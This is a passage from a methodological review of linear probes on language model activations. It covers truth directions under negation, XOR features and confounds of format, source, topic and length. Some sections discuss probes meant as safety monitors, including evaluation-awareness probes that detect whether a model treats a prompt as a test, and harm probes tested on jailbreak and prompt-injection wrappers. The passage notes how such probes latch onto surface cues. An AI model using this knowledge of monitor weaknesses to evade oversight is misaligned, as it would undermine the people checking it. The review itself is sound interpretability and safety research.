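Adding negations to the city statements increased all four effects, for logistic probes as well. Adding the opposite number comparisons greatly reduced the effects on the 13B model, which surprised Marks and Tegmark because the same addition had improved accuracy. The length of the step may explain the reduction. The intervention added the difference between the average true and false activations, which is 2t + 2i for one form of statement and 2t for both forms together. On the 13B model, the two kinds of number comparison separated in opposite directions, so i was longer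 than t and the combined step was much shorter. On the 70B model, they separated along a common direction, and the effects hardly changed. All the test statements were affirmative, so the experiment doesn't show how the directions act on negated ones.

### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fitted both components explicitly. Their general truth direction, t_G, separates true from false statements of either polarity. Their polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, also separates true from false statements, but with opposite signs for affirmative and negated ones. If truth and polarity are each coded as ±1, t_G corresponds to t and t_P to i.

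As *Truth is Universal* reports, true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace in LLaMA3-8B (both the base and the instruction-tuned version), LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. A classifier that takes account of both truth and polarity distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The researchers also applied it to 52 more realistic scenarios, in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself generated the lies. There it reached 95 ± 2%, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for contrast-consistent search, a method that learns from pairs of opposite statements without truth labels. (Conference slides by Bürger and colleagues give 93.8 ± 1.5% for a linear classifier on the 52 scenarios.)

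The difference between 95% and 79% is about eight scenarios. The two results also come from different fitting methods, so the difference doesn't isolate the benefit of including negated statements. The explanation for the earlier failures has stronger support, because the same geometry appeared in models from two families.

It is less certain that t_G represents truth itself. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might instead combine other features that happen to agree with truth in the test data. If so, it could fail on French text, for example. One author agreed that they could not rule this out, though t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement, the realistic lies and statements with different final punctuation.

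### Model, layer or training data

Researchers disagreed about whether Levinstein and Herrmann's result was due to the probe or the language model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute it more to the language model. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a test as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

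Both Llama-2-7B models failed on all six topics. The Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models succeeded on four, Llama-3.1-70B on five, and its instruction-tuned version on all six. In the more capable models, simple linear probes did about as well as neural networks. The probes also depended on what the model had learned. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, the AUROC on ordinary held-out statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

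An AUROC just above 0.5 is a low bar for success, since in the derivation it requires only that t be longer than i. The negated test statements were also about the same claims as the affirmative training statements, but with opposite labels. Memorizing claims would therefore have pushed the results below 0.5, which makes the successes more convincing and the failures less convincing.

Bao and colleagues also used activations from only one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they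 ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked well on both polarities.

Poulis and colleagues then measured how much each of Bürger and colleagues' directions contributed to the truth-related variance in the activations. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, both explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. If these shares are proportional to |i|² and |t|² and the directions are perpendicular, the formula above gives −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. An affirmative-only difference-in-means probe would then rank negated statements backwards at layer 7 and at chance level at layer 12, and would start to work in later layers. This matches the logistic probes'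 behavior fairly well.

Poulis and colleagues interpret the early probes as mostly capturing polarity. But a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't have learned polarity, because polarity doesn't vary in its training data. It more likely captures whether the underlying claim is correct, at a stage where the model has linked Paris with France but has not yet combined that link with "not".

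Their results also weaken the conclusion that the model causes the failure. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and its instruction-tuned version at layer 13, near the layers where t and i are equally strong, so the formula would predict mixed results across topics. At least for city statements, the instruction-tuned model represents truth consistently a few layers later. The failure requires both a strong interaction at the chosen layer and a training set with only one polarity, so a researcher can avoid it by reading a later layer or adding negated statements. Adding negated statements is safer because the best layer differs between tasks and the researcher may not know it in advance.

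### XORs of unrelated features

A statement's underlying claim is correct when the statement is either true or negated, but not both. This feature is the exclusive or (XOR) of truth and negation, and it is obviously useful to a model. Experiments on LLaMA-2-13B in 2024 tested whether the model also represents XORs with no apparent use.

The experimenter put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and gave each statement's negation the same speaker as the original. This design crossed three features, the speaker, the presence of "not" and the truth of the statement. Linear probes on the final period at layer 14 predicted with nearly perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared, even though this has nothing to do with where cities are.

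The result persisted when the experimenter subtracted the average activation of affirmative statements from the activation of each affirmative statement, and did the same for negated statements. Afterwards, a linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR of "not" with either the speaker or truth. Other versions of the experiment put the names at the end, or added "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" to random text. Probes again detected the XORs with perfect or near-perfect accuracy.

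To test whether high-dimensional activations contain such combinations by chance, the experimenter shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices. This preserves many of the matrices' statistical properties but destroys what the model has learned. Probes could still detect the speaker and "not", because each word keeps a consistent vector even in a shuffled network. But their accuracy on the XOR of the two was no better than the 75% that a plain "or" achieves.

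This control rules out only the simplest version of the chance explanation. A commenter passed artificial features through random networks and found that XORs became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained language models often represent the same information redundantly, so some XORs may arise as by-products. Another commenter suggested that a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, for example because both compete for the same attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). In the earlier notation, this means that i is not exactly zero.

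### When a constant nuisance variable matters

Readable XORs seem to pose an alarming problem for training data, because a probe could fail when a feature that was constant in training changes, and no dataset can vary every feature that a model represents. If every training statement begins with "Alice:", for example, the probe learns a mixture of truth and its interaction with the constant feature, as it does with an all-affirmative dataset. If truth and the interaction were equally strong, the probe would fall to chance on statements that begin with "Bob:".

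Probes usually do better than this argument predicts. In the same experiments, a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, although transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much poorer. The main reply in the discussion was that models represent basic features more strongly than combinations of them, because combinations are either by-products or less useful for predicting text. The activations supported this, since the direction of greatest variance corresponded to "not" and the third to the speaker, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

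A probe can detect a small interaction perfectly if there is little noise along i, even if the interaction barely affects a truth probe. For example, if i is a tenth as long as t, the formula above gives 0.98, so a difference-in-means probe separates true from false almost as widely for the new speaker as for the old one. The accuracy of an XOR probe is therefore a poor measure of how much the interaction will distort a truth probe.

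Logistic regression can be more vulnerable, because it gives extra weight to directions with little noise. Suppose i is a fifth as long as t, and the noise variance along i is a tenth of that along t. For a difference-in-means probe, the gap between true and false for the new speaker is 92% of the gap for the old one. For Fisher's linear discriminant, which logistic regression approximates under the conditions described earlier, it is

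(1 − 0.04/0.1) / (1 + 0.04/0.1) = 0.43,

or 43%. Weak interactions can thus still matter, depending on the noise and the fitting method.

A model's number of dimensions also limits how many combinations of features it can represent. Each subset of *n* binary features has its own XOR. A commenter used a theorem about matrices of plus and minus signs to show that a linear probe can read all these XORs only if the model has at least about 2^(*n*/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120, enough for at most 24 features if they can occur in every combination. A language model represents far more features, so most of the higher-order XORs must be missing or imperfect. The limit still allows many XORs of two features, which are the ones that cause problems when a dataset holds one feature constant.

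Attempts to replicate the main result found weaker effects. One commenter added "Alice" or "Bob" to 100,000 product reviews and probed a different language model for the XOR of name and sentiment. Probes for the name and for sentiment each exceeded 90% accuracy, but accuracy on the XOR was 75% or less, depending on the layer. A probe that read both features perfectly could reach 75% by computing their OR instead. Other commenters tested Pythia-70M, a very small model, and found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. The original statements were short and followed a fixed template, which may have made combinations of features unusually easy to read.

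Poulis and colleagues later tested one XOR, that of truth and negation, and confirmed that it can be stronger than truth in early layers. There is much less evidence for strong interactions between arbitrary features. Polarity therefore deserves more attention than most variables a dataset holds constant, because the model has to compute whether a claim is correct before it can compute whether the negated statement is true.

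### Accuracy below chance from a random split

In the shuffled network, some probes for truth scored well below 50% on held-out statements. Readers found this suspicious, since a probe that has learned nothing should score about 50%. According to the discussion, the cause was how the experimenter had split the data.

The dataset contained 1,500 city statements and 1,500 negations, balanced so that, for example, the word "India" did not predict truth. The experimenter trained the probe on a random 80% of the statements and tested it on the rest. Because the full dataset was balanced, if more than half of the training statements about India were true, fewer than half of the test statements about India were. A probe that learned this accidental correlation would then apply it to test statements where the correlation was reversed. With 5,120 dimensions and 2,400 training statements, a probe can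 easily learn many such accidental correlations.

The effect can be large when few statements share a topic. Suppose 10 statements mention India, 5 of them true, and 2 of the 10 are randomly chosen for the test set. A classifier predicts whichever label is more common in the training set, and guesses if they are equally common. With probability 5/9, the test set has one true and one false statement, so the training labels are balanced and the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%. With probability 4/9, both test statements have the same label, which is then less common in the training set, so the classifier gets both wrong. Its overall expected accuracy is 28%. With the same proportion of statements in the test set, it would be about 42% for 100 statements about India and about 47% for 1,000.

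Averaging over many random splits doesn't help, because the expected accuracy is below 50% for each one. One commenter suggested drawing both the training and test sets from the full dataset with replacement, which removes the opposite correlations but lets some statements appear in both sets. Splitting within strata, as described earlier, avoids both problems if the strata include the country. Another option is to put all the statements about a country in the same set, so that a chance correlation in the training data has no opposite counterpart in the test data.

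Exact balance thus makes careful splitting more important. If a coin flip decided each statement's label independently, a surplus of one label in the training part would not affect the labels in the test part. The artifact can produce below-chance accuracy even when a probe has not learned a reversed feature. But it can't explain the reversal that Poulis and colleagues found, because the same statements gave an AUROC near 0 in early layers and good results in later ones. It also doesn't explain the result of Levinstein and Herrmann's first test, which left the whole test topic out of training.

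### What balancing polarity fixes

The best evidence for including both polarities is Marks and Tegmark's comparison on LLaMA-2, where adding negated city statements to the training data improved classification of negated statements on another topic. Bürger and colleagues' results extend the geometric explanation to LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. These experiments compare one polarity with both, so they don't test whether half of each class needs to be negated, as the derivation implies for a difference-in-means probe. If Bao and colleagues are right that t grows relative to i in more capable models, a shortage of negated statements may harm probes less in those models.

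Training on both polarities can also help probes with other logical structures. Bao and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or". All the probes scored above 0.5 on every topic, although "or" was harder on three of the topics. Counting was more difficult in experiments by Poulis and colleagues, who used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The longer lists also made the statements longer, so length may have contributed to the drop.

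Balanced polarity doesn't protect a probe from other confounds. Von Klinski and colleagues found that an earlier truth probe, trained on both affirmative and negated statements, was almost completely reversed on their formatting test. Changing the prompt can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the new probe directions for simple factual statements were almost at right angles to the old ones in some layers, and the old probes became much less accurate there. Putting unrelated words before the statement instead, with "Answer:" still after it, changed the directions less. A probing dataset usually has a single prompt format, so format is another variable that stays constant in training and may change in use.

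## Experiments on topic, format and source

Inserting "not" is enough to vary a statement's polarity, but topic, format and source are harder to vary. Researchers often take the examples for each label from a different dataset, and two datasets usually differ in topic, format and style.

### Crossing format with context

Some probes are trained to detect *evaluation awareness*, which is whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as a real request. The usual training set contrasts benchmark questions with chat messages, so layout predicts the label. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) combined each layout with each label and trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

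| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual | ShareGPT messages |

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K test knowledge, science and arithmetic, and MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues. ShareGPT is a collection of chats that ChatGPT users shared. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the messages. Devbunova trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages of matched length, and a balanced probe on all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each layer-24 probe classified as evaluation.

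| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe clearly relied on format. Rewriting ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions raised the share it classified as evaluation from 0% to 94.5%, even though the messages still came from ShareGPT. Rewriting them in an academic tone without the benchmark layout left the share near zero, so formal language does not explain the change. The share for messages in benchmark format was almost the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. The probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions before Devbunova removed the answers that DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in.

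Training on all four cells cut the 94.5% to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that the balanced probe learned the underlying concept. The experiment doesn't establish this, because source still predicts the label perfectly. All of the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts come from ShareGPT. A message about web design is still about web design after DeepSeek-V3 turns it into a multiple-choice question, so a probe that recognized the subjects ShareGPT users write about could produce the same results. Devbunova tested the balanced probe on a random 20% of the same four cells, where source predicts the label as well as it did in training.

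The rewriting adds DeepSeek-V3's style as another possible cue. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the prompts in only one cell, so within the benchmark format its style always indicates deployment. The skin-lesion photographs with pasted patches had a similar flaw. Having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the prompts in every cell would have removed the style cue, but not the difference in source.

The only test on new sources used 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and both probes classified all of them as deployment. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using the probes as general safety monitors, but it is also evidence that the balanced probe does not detect evaluations in general. The prompts' resemblance to real user requests does not seem to explain the result, because the balanced probe classified all the opening lines of MuTual dialogues as evaluation, and those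 hardly look like tests either.

Chat datasets are also easy to tell apart. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B to identify a conversation's source from the user's messages. The probes distinguished ShareGPT from WildChat, another collection of chatbot conversations, with 86.2% accuracy. When there were three datasets to choose from, training on 400 conversations from each gave 65.3% accuracy, while using only the numbers of turns and words gave 38.8% with the full training set. Devbunova had 1,076 prompts in each of the two standard cells, so the balanced probe probably had enough data to learn to distinguish prompts by source.

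A better test would include several sources of each kind of prompt in both formats and hold some sources out of training entirely. Even then, "context" would be an awkward label because it describes where a prompt came from, which may not be clear from the text. For example, a multiple-choice question based on a user's message counts as deployment only because of its origin.

### Changing the framing around identical text

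A researcher can remove topic and source as cues by using the same task under both labels and changing only the sentences around it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, then put identical tasks into all 36 combinations. Each combination gave one difference-in-means direction per model. Across ten open models, directions from the same two framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different combinations.

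When each label has only one framing, the framing's wording predicts the label perfectly, even though topic and source do not. Adding tasks doesn't help, because a single task already gives almost the same direction as the full set. The wording can also change conclusions about models. When Noël replaced only the deployment framing in tests on four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score went from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the trends were similar on separate halves of the test data.

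*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts, matched in style, length and topic. According to the paper, the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Noël's results are a reason for more caution, since pairs matched on all three variables can still share particular wording. Using many framings for each label would reduce this problem, because the parts of the direction specific to each framing would partly average out.

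Noël also examined a common test set for these probes. Its evaluation examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its deployment examples are real user requests. A classifier using only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993. Noël then built directions with no information about evaluation by randomly flipping the sign of each training pair's difference. With the best layer chosen for each direction, as in the published method, their scores were 70% to 116% of the published scores. The choice of layer accounts for part of this performance, since even a random direction separates the classes somewhat better at some layers than at others.

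A probe may use more than surface words even when a word-count classifier also scores well. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On queries with misleading surface cues, the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 8B probe fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, while that of a word-count classifier fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The probe evidently relied partly on surface cues, but its lead over the classifier doubled from 11 to 22 percentage points. A test set without misleading cues would have understated what the probe had learned beyond the words.

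### Sources that occur with only one label

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning, with 250 questions from a different benchmark for each. LogiQA 2.0 supplied the deductive questions, ARC-Challenge the inductive ones, and αNLI the abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation of two observations. A linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used regression to predict each activation from the question's source, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what was left scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

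That drop would have occurred even if the model represented deduction perfectly. Source and label are the same variable in this dataset, so regressing out source subtracts almost exactly the average activation of each class. The LEACE theorem implies that this leaves essentially nothing for a linear probe to use. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal. A probe could also reach the original 100% just by detecting which benchmark an example came from, so this dataset can't show whether the model represents kinds of reasoning.

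Reweighting can't solve the problem either, because six of the nine combinations of source and label have no examples. The researcher has to find or write examples for those combinations, such as different kinds of reasoning within LogiQA. Adding a second source for each label does not create overlap, but it does provide a test, because a probe that fails on the new sources probably learned to recognize the old ones instead of the label.

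Safety datasets often take harmful requests from one collection and ordinary instructions from another. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes trained with instructions from the Dolly dataset as the harmless class. The probes were at least 99.3% accurate on four sets of harmful requests but only 18% to 37% accurate on versions that controlled for surface patterns. The paper attributes the failure to the probes' reliance on typical instruction formats and trigger words.

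In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) avoid separate sources by constructing pairs. Anthropic's model Claude rewrites each harmful request in the style of a real user and writes a harmless twin that keeps as many of its words as possible. For example, a question about printing passable banknotes becomes harmless when it concerns stage money. Wu and Wei also track words that keep appearing on one side and use them on the other side in later pairs. They then place both requests in the same jailbreak prompt, chosen from 261 wrappers, or in the same document for a prompt-injection test, so that each pair gives its wrapper one harmful and one harmless example.

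Wu and Wei also built a truth dataset from pairs that differ only in the answer, such as which army a person served in. With a million labels, probes that read every layer of a Qwen2.5 model reached an AUROC of 0.82 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.94 at 72 billion, so probes can work well even when the two classes share nearly all their text. In the harm pairs, if Claude's harmless versions have a recognizable style, a probe can still learn it, and test pairs produced the same way won't reveal the problem.

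### Pairing within topics and splitting by topic

In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) used pairs to control for topic in questions from cancer patients. They grouped 79,658 Czech queries from a hospital's website into topic clusters. Oncologists helped define scales from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and the sensitivity of the topic. The probes read the output vectors of embedding models rather than a chatbot's internal activations, but the algebra is the same.

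Topic is a serious confound here, since questions about liver metastases tend to be more urgent than questions about parking. Suppose a query about topic *k* with grade *g* has the embedding

*e* = c*ₖ* + *g*u + noise,

where c*ₖ* is the vector for the topic and u the direction for urgency. Subtracting a grade-0 query from a grade-2 query on the same topic gives 2u plus noise, because c*ₖ* cancels. Without pairs, the difference in means also contains the difference between the average topic vectors of the two grades. Pairing therefore removes topic from the fitted direction, unless topic also changes how the model represents urgency.

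The team also kept all the queries from a cluster in the same split (training, validation or test). This prevents a probe from scoring well by recognizing particular topics from training, but broad differences, such as the one between clinical and administrative questions, recur across many clusters and can still inflate the test score. Splitting by cluster also doesn't change how topic affects the fitted direction.

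The table gives the main results. Agreement is quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It penalizes errors of two grades more than errors of one. The probe figures come from about 90 real queries.

| | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | Topic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-2 training queries with a paired grade-0 query | 79% | 54% | 0% |
| Agreement between probe and oncologists | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
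| Agreement between oncologists | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Variance in probe scores explained by topic | 12% | 22% | 81% |

The team could not form pairs for topic sensitivity, because making a query more or less sensitive usually means changing its topic. Instead, they compared most of the sensitive queries with the average of all grade-0 queries, which were mainly administrative. The resulting probe mostly separated clinical from administrative questions. Splitting the data by topic, so that no cluster appeared in both training and test data, evidently did not make up for the lack of pairs.

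The table can't show how much pairing helped, because topic sensitivity depends on topic by definition. Retraining the medical-urgency probe without pairs would isolate the effect. The agreement figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the team tried 13 combinations of embedding model and instruction and chose the best for each scale using the same real queries the figures are based on.

Source is also a confound in the urgency probes. The logs contained only 28 queries with the highest medical urgency and 2 with the highest psychological urgency, and the team reserved all of them for evaluation. A language model wrote the grade-2 training queries by rewriting real ones, so generated text coincided with high urgency in training. The medical urgency probe scored about the same on real queries (0.65) as on synthetic ones (0.63), which is reassuring because a probe that only detected generated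 text could not have ranked the real queries correctly. The evidence is much weaker for the highest psychological grade, where about 97% of the queries in the evaluation pool were synthetic.

A grouped split matters more when the data contain more related texts. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a word-count classifier to separate older books from newer ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when no author appeared in both training and test data. In Noël's test set, by contrast, only 5 of the 400 items repeated another item's text, and keeping repeats together changed the AUROC from 0.994 to 0.993. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a riskier split, which divided 784 prompts from 21 templated files without regard to file. Near-duplicates could therefore appear in both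 training and test data, which would favor the text baselines at least as much as the probe.

### Coarse and incorrect topic labels

Balancing by topic requires a topic label for every text, and texts in the same broad category can still differ greatly. Suh and Chang had a language model label conversations by topic, by what the user wanted, and by how later messages related to earlier ones. They then selected subsets of two datasets so that the distributions of these labels, and of the numbers of turns and tokens, matched. Probes trained on the matched data still identified the source with 74.9% to 83.2% accuracy, only 3 to 6 percentage points less than before matching.

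Matching on the source classifier's scores worked better, reducing the differences in every category without using category labels. For one pair of datasets, the difference in what users wanted fell from 13.1 percentage points to 1.6, close to the 1.3 expected between random halves of one dataset. The score works like a propensity score for source. As with matching on embeddings, using this method to match harmful texts with harmless ones could remove the difference in harmfulness itself.

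Errors in topic labels also leave part of the confound in place. Suppose a dataset has two equally common topics, and 80% of the statements on one topic are true, compared with 20% on the other. A classifier assigns the topics, making errors at random, and the researcher balances truth within each assigned topic. The table shows how well the real topic predicts truth after balancing.

| Topic labels that are wrong | Best guess of truth from assigned topic | Best guess of truth from real topic |
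|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 50% | 54% |
| 5% | 50% | 58% |
| 10% | 50% | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 72% |

If 10% of topic labels are wrong, balancing leaves nearly half of the original difference in topic between true and false statements. This happens because balancing gives more weight to uncommon combinations of topic and truth value, which contain many of the mislabeled statements. Among statements assigned to the mostly true topic, for example, 31% of the false ones really belong to the other topic, compared with 3% of the true ones. A balance check that uses the assigned topics will miss the remaining difference, so researchers should check a sample of labels by hand, especially in the smallest cells. Errors that depend on the property being probed, such as labeling any dangerous chemistry question as "crime", can be worse than random ones.

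### Texts split by date

Research on *membership inference*, the task of deciding whether a model saw a text in training, shows how hard it is to match two sources after the fact. Researchers often use older texts as members and newer ones as non-members. Das and colleagues tested simple methods that did not use the model on eight such datasets, and on each dataset these methods did better than the best published attack that used the model. The table gives four examples. The last two columns show the percentage of members detected at a false-positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

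| Dataset | Attempt to match the two groups | Remaining cue | Best attack using the model | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | None | Dates and vocabulary | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| Gutenberg (books) | Same range of publication years | Format of the preface | 18.8 | 55.1 |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Captions hard to tell apart on average | Rare characters | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| arXiv (papers) | Consecutive months | New terms | 2.5 | 2.7 |

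The Gutenberg researchers had matched the books on publication year, but the members had been added to the online library earlier, when its prefaces linked to files ending in ".htm" instead of ".html". Publication year was only a proxy for the differences between the groups. Without the prefaces, 16.6% of the members were still identifiable from their text. The image captions show that two groups can be similar on average and still differ in their most unusual examples.

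*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies a similar control by running the same test on a second model that never saw the data. Only accuracy above the second model's counts as evidence of membership.

Devbunova's problem, an unlisted source difference, also arises when researchers try to correct for it statistically. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained probes to detect whether benchmark questions had been in a model's training data. A text-based classifier separated the two halves of WikiMIA with about 86% accuracy, so Braun's procedure gives no verdict on that dataset. On better-matched data from the Pile, a public training corpus, the classifier performed at chance.

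Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's is an unreliable correction. In Braun's simulations without any memorization, a test based on this difference gave false positives 3% of the time when the classifier had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. The larger classifier was less accurate because it had more weights to estimate from the same data, which made the probe look better.

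Braun instead looks at how the probe's accuracy changes across layers. To estimate the pattern that text differences alone would produce, Braun takes questions the model has not seen, splits them by a surface variable and trains probes to tell the two groups apart. Braun then subtracts this pattern. The correction worked well in simulations where the surface variable was closely tied to the real difference between the groups. When the variable was a poorer proxy for that difference, the test's chance of detecting a real effect fell from 0.825 to 0.450.

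When the split was repeated on real models with different random seeds, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test's estimate of chance variation. The only significant result had a *p*-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for this extra variation. All four comparisons on the Pile were null, as were those on models whose developers had deliberately inserted benchmark questions into the training data 7 or 50 times. Because the test has limited sensitivity, these null results don't rule out a memorization signal in the activations.

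The developers had chosen the inserted questions at random from a larger set, so the text classifier could not distinguish them from the rest. Random assignment balances every property of the questions on average, including those that nobody has listed. Researchers can't randomly assign truth or harmfulness to an existing text, but they can randomly decide which questions a model should answer honestly and which with a lie. Topic and source then differ between the labels only by chance, although the wording of the two instructions still differs, as in Noël's experiment.

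## Experiments on length, and what balancing costs

Length is easier to measure exactly than topic or source, but it can still be hard to balance because two collections of text may have few lengths in common. Nabi (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Fixed Directions* while training probes to distinguish reasoning prompts from factual-recall prompts in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model.

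### Matching reasoning and recall prompts

Nabi began with math problems from MATH-500 for reasoning and short factual questions from PopQA for recall. The math problems were so much longer that the number of tokens alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing prompts of nearly identical length left only 20 examples, too few to test a probe with 1,024 weights. Nabi then added GSM8K to the reasoning prompts and TriviaQA to the recall prompts, and sampled the two labels to match within length bins 10 tokens wide. This produced 400 prompts from a pool of 97,477. The table gives the results on those prompts, with the best layer for each probe.

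| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Word counts, with more weight on rare words | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Difference-in-means probe | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Logistic probe | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The increase from 20 to 400 does not show how much more data bins keep than pairs do, because the pool also grew. The fraction kept, 400 out of 97,477, does not measure how much data matching discards either, because most of the pool is trivia questions. The two reasoning datasets contain fewer than 8,000 problems, so a dataset with equal classes could not have exceeded 16,000 even without matching. Since 400 is a round number, Nabi also seems to have chosen the size rather than run out of matches.

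The bins were probably too wide. If every bin contains equal numbers of both labels, the reasoning prompt is longer in exactly half of the pairs drawn from different bins. Only pairs within a bin can raise the AUROC of length above 0.5. To reach 0.66, about a third of all pairs must share a bin, even if length separates the labels perfectly within each bin. Most of the 400 prompts therefore seem to lie in a few bins, where narrower bins or closer pairing would have removed more of the difference in length.

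The word-count result is a bigger problem. All the prompts in each of the four datasets have the same label, so the probe may be detecting mathematical vocabulary or the style of a particular dataset. Nabi acknowledges this and claims only that the probe separates these groups of prompts, not that it has found a general direction for reasoning.

A single difference-in-means direction can combine several cues, such as length, topic and format, because it adds up the shifts from every feature that differs between the classes. Nabi's finding that a single direction does as well as the full probe therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the probe is unlikely to combine cues. Both classifiers are also nearly perfect, so the full probe could not have scored noticeably higher. This is one small study of one model, but the same problem is likely whenever the two labels come from different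 datasets.

### Finer bins and more variables

Devbunova, whose standard probe detected benchmark format instead of evaluation, matched lengths with finer bins. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the original ShareGPT messages. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 percentile bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each, for 1,076 examples per side. Percentile bins are narrow where many texts have similar lengths. If lengths are bell-shaped, the calculation used earlier for Cochran's strata implies that 30 bins remove about 99% of a small difference in means.

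This matching covered only the two groups that trained the standard probe. The MuTual lines in the balanced dataset were shorter and the rewritten ShareGPT messages slightly longer, so evaluation prompts were still shorter on average than deployment prompts. Devbunova also matched length in characters rather than tokens, and a question full of numbers and symbols can have more tokens than a chat message with the same number of characters.

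Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, balanced six variables at once. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about one group of aliases followed by facts about another. Probes could classify aliases by group from the activations, even aliases not in the probes' training data. To check whether the probes were only detecting, say, larger activations, the researchers computed six statistics of each activation vector: its length, largest value, mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. They divided each statistic into *N* bins and kept equal numbers of vectors from both groups in each of the *N*⁶ combinations.

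Five bins per statistic give 15,625 combinations, and 15 bins give 11.4 million, but the probes had only 12,800 training examples. Far fewer combinations actually occur, partly because a vector's length follows exactly from its mean and standard deviation. Even so, many combinations will contain only one group, and balancing discards the examples in them. The text does not report how many examples remained.

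Krasheninnikov and colleagues separated the effect of balancing from the effect of losing data by also training probes on random subsets of the same size. The balanced probes did about as well as these at all but two or three of the last ten token positions, where they were less accurate. Balancing seven statistics of the model's output, such as its entropy, affected the same two positions somewhat more. The probes could therefore still tell the groups apart after balancing. This result is fairly convincing because matching on properties of the activations could also have removed part of the real difference.

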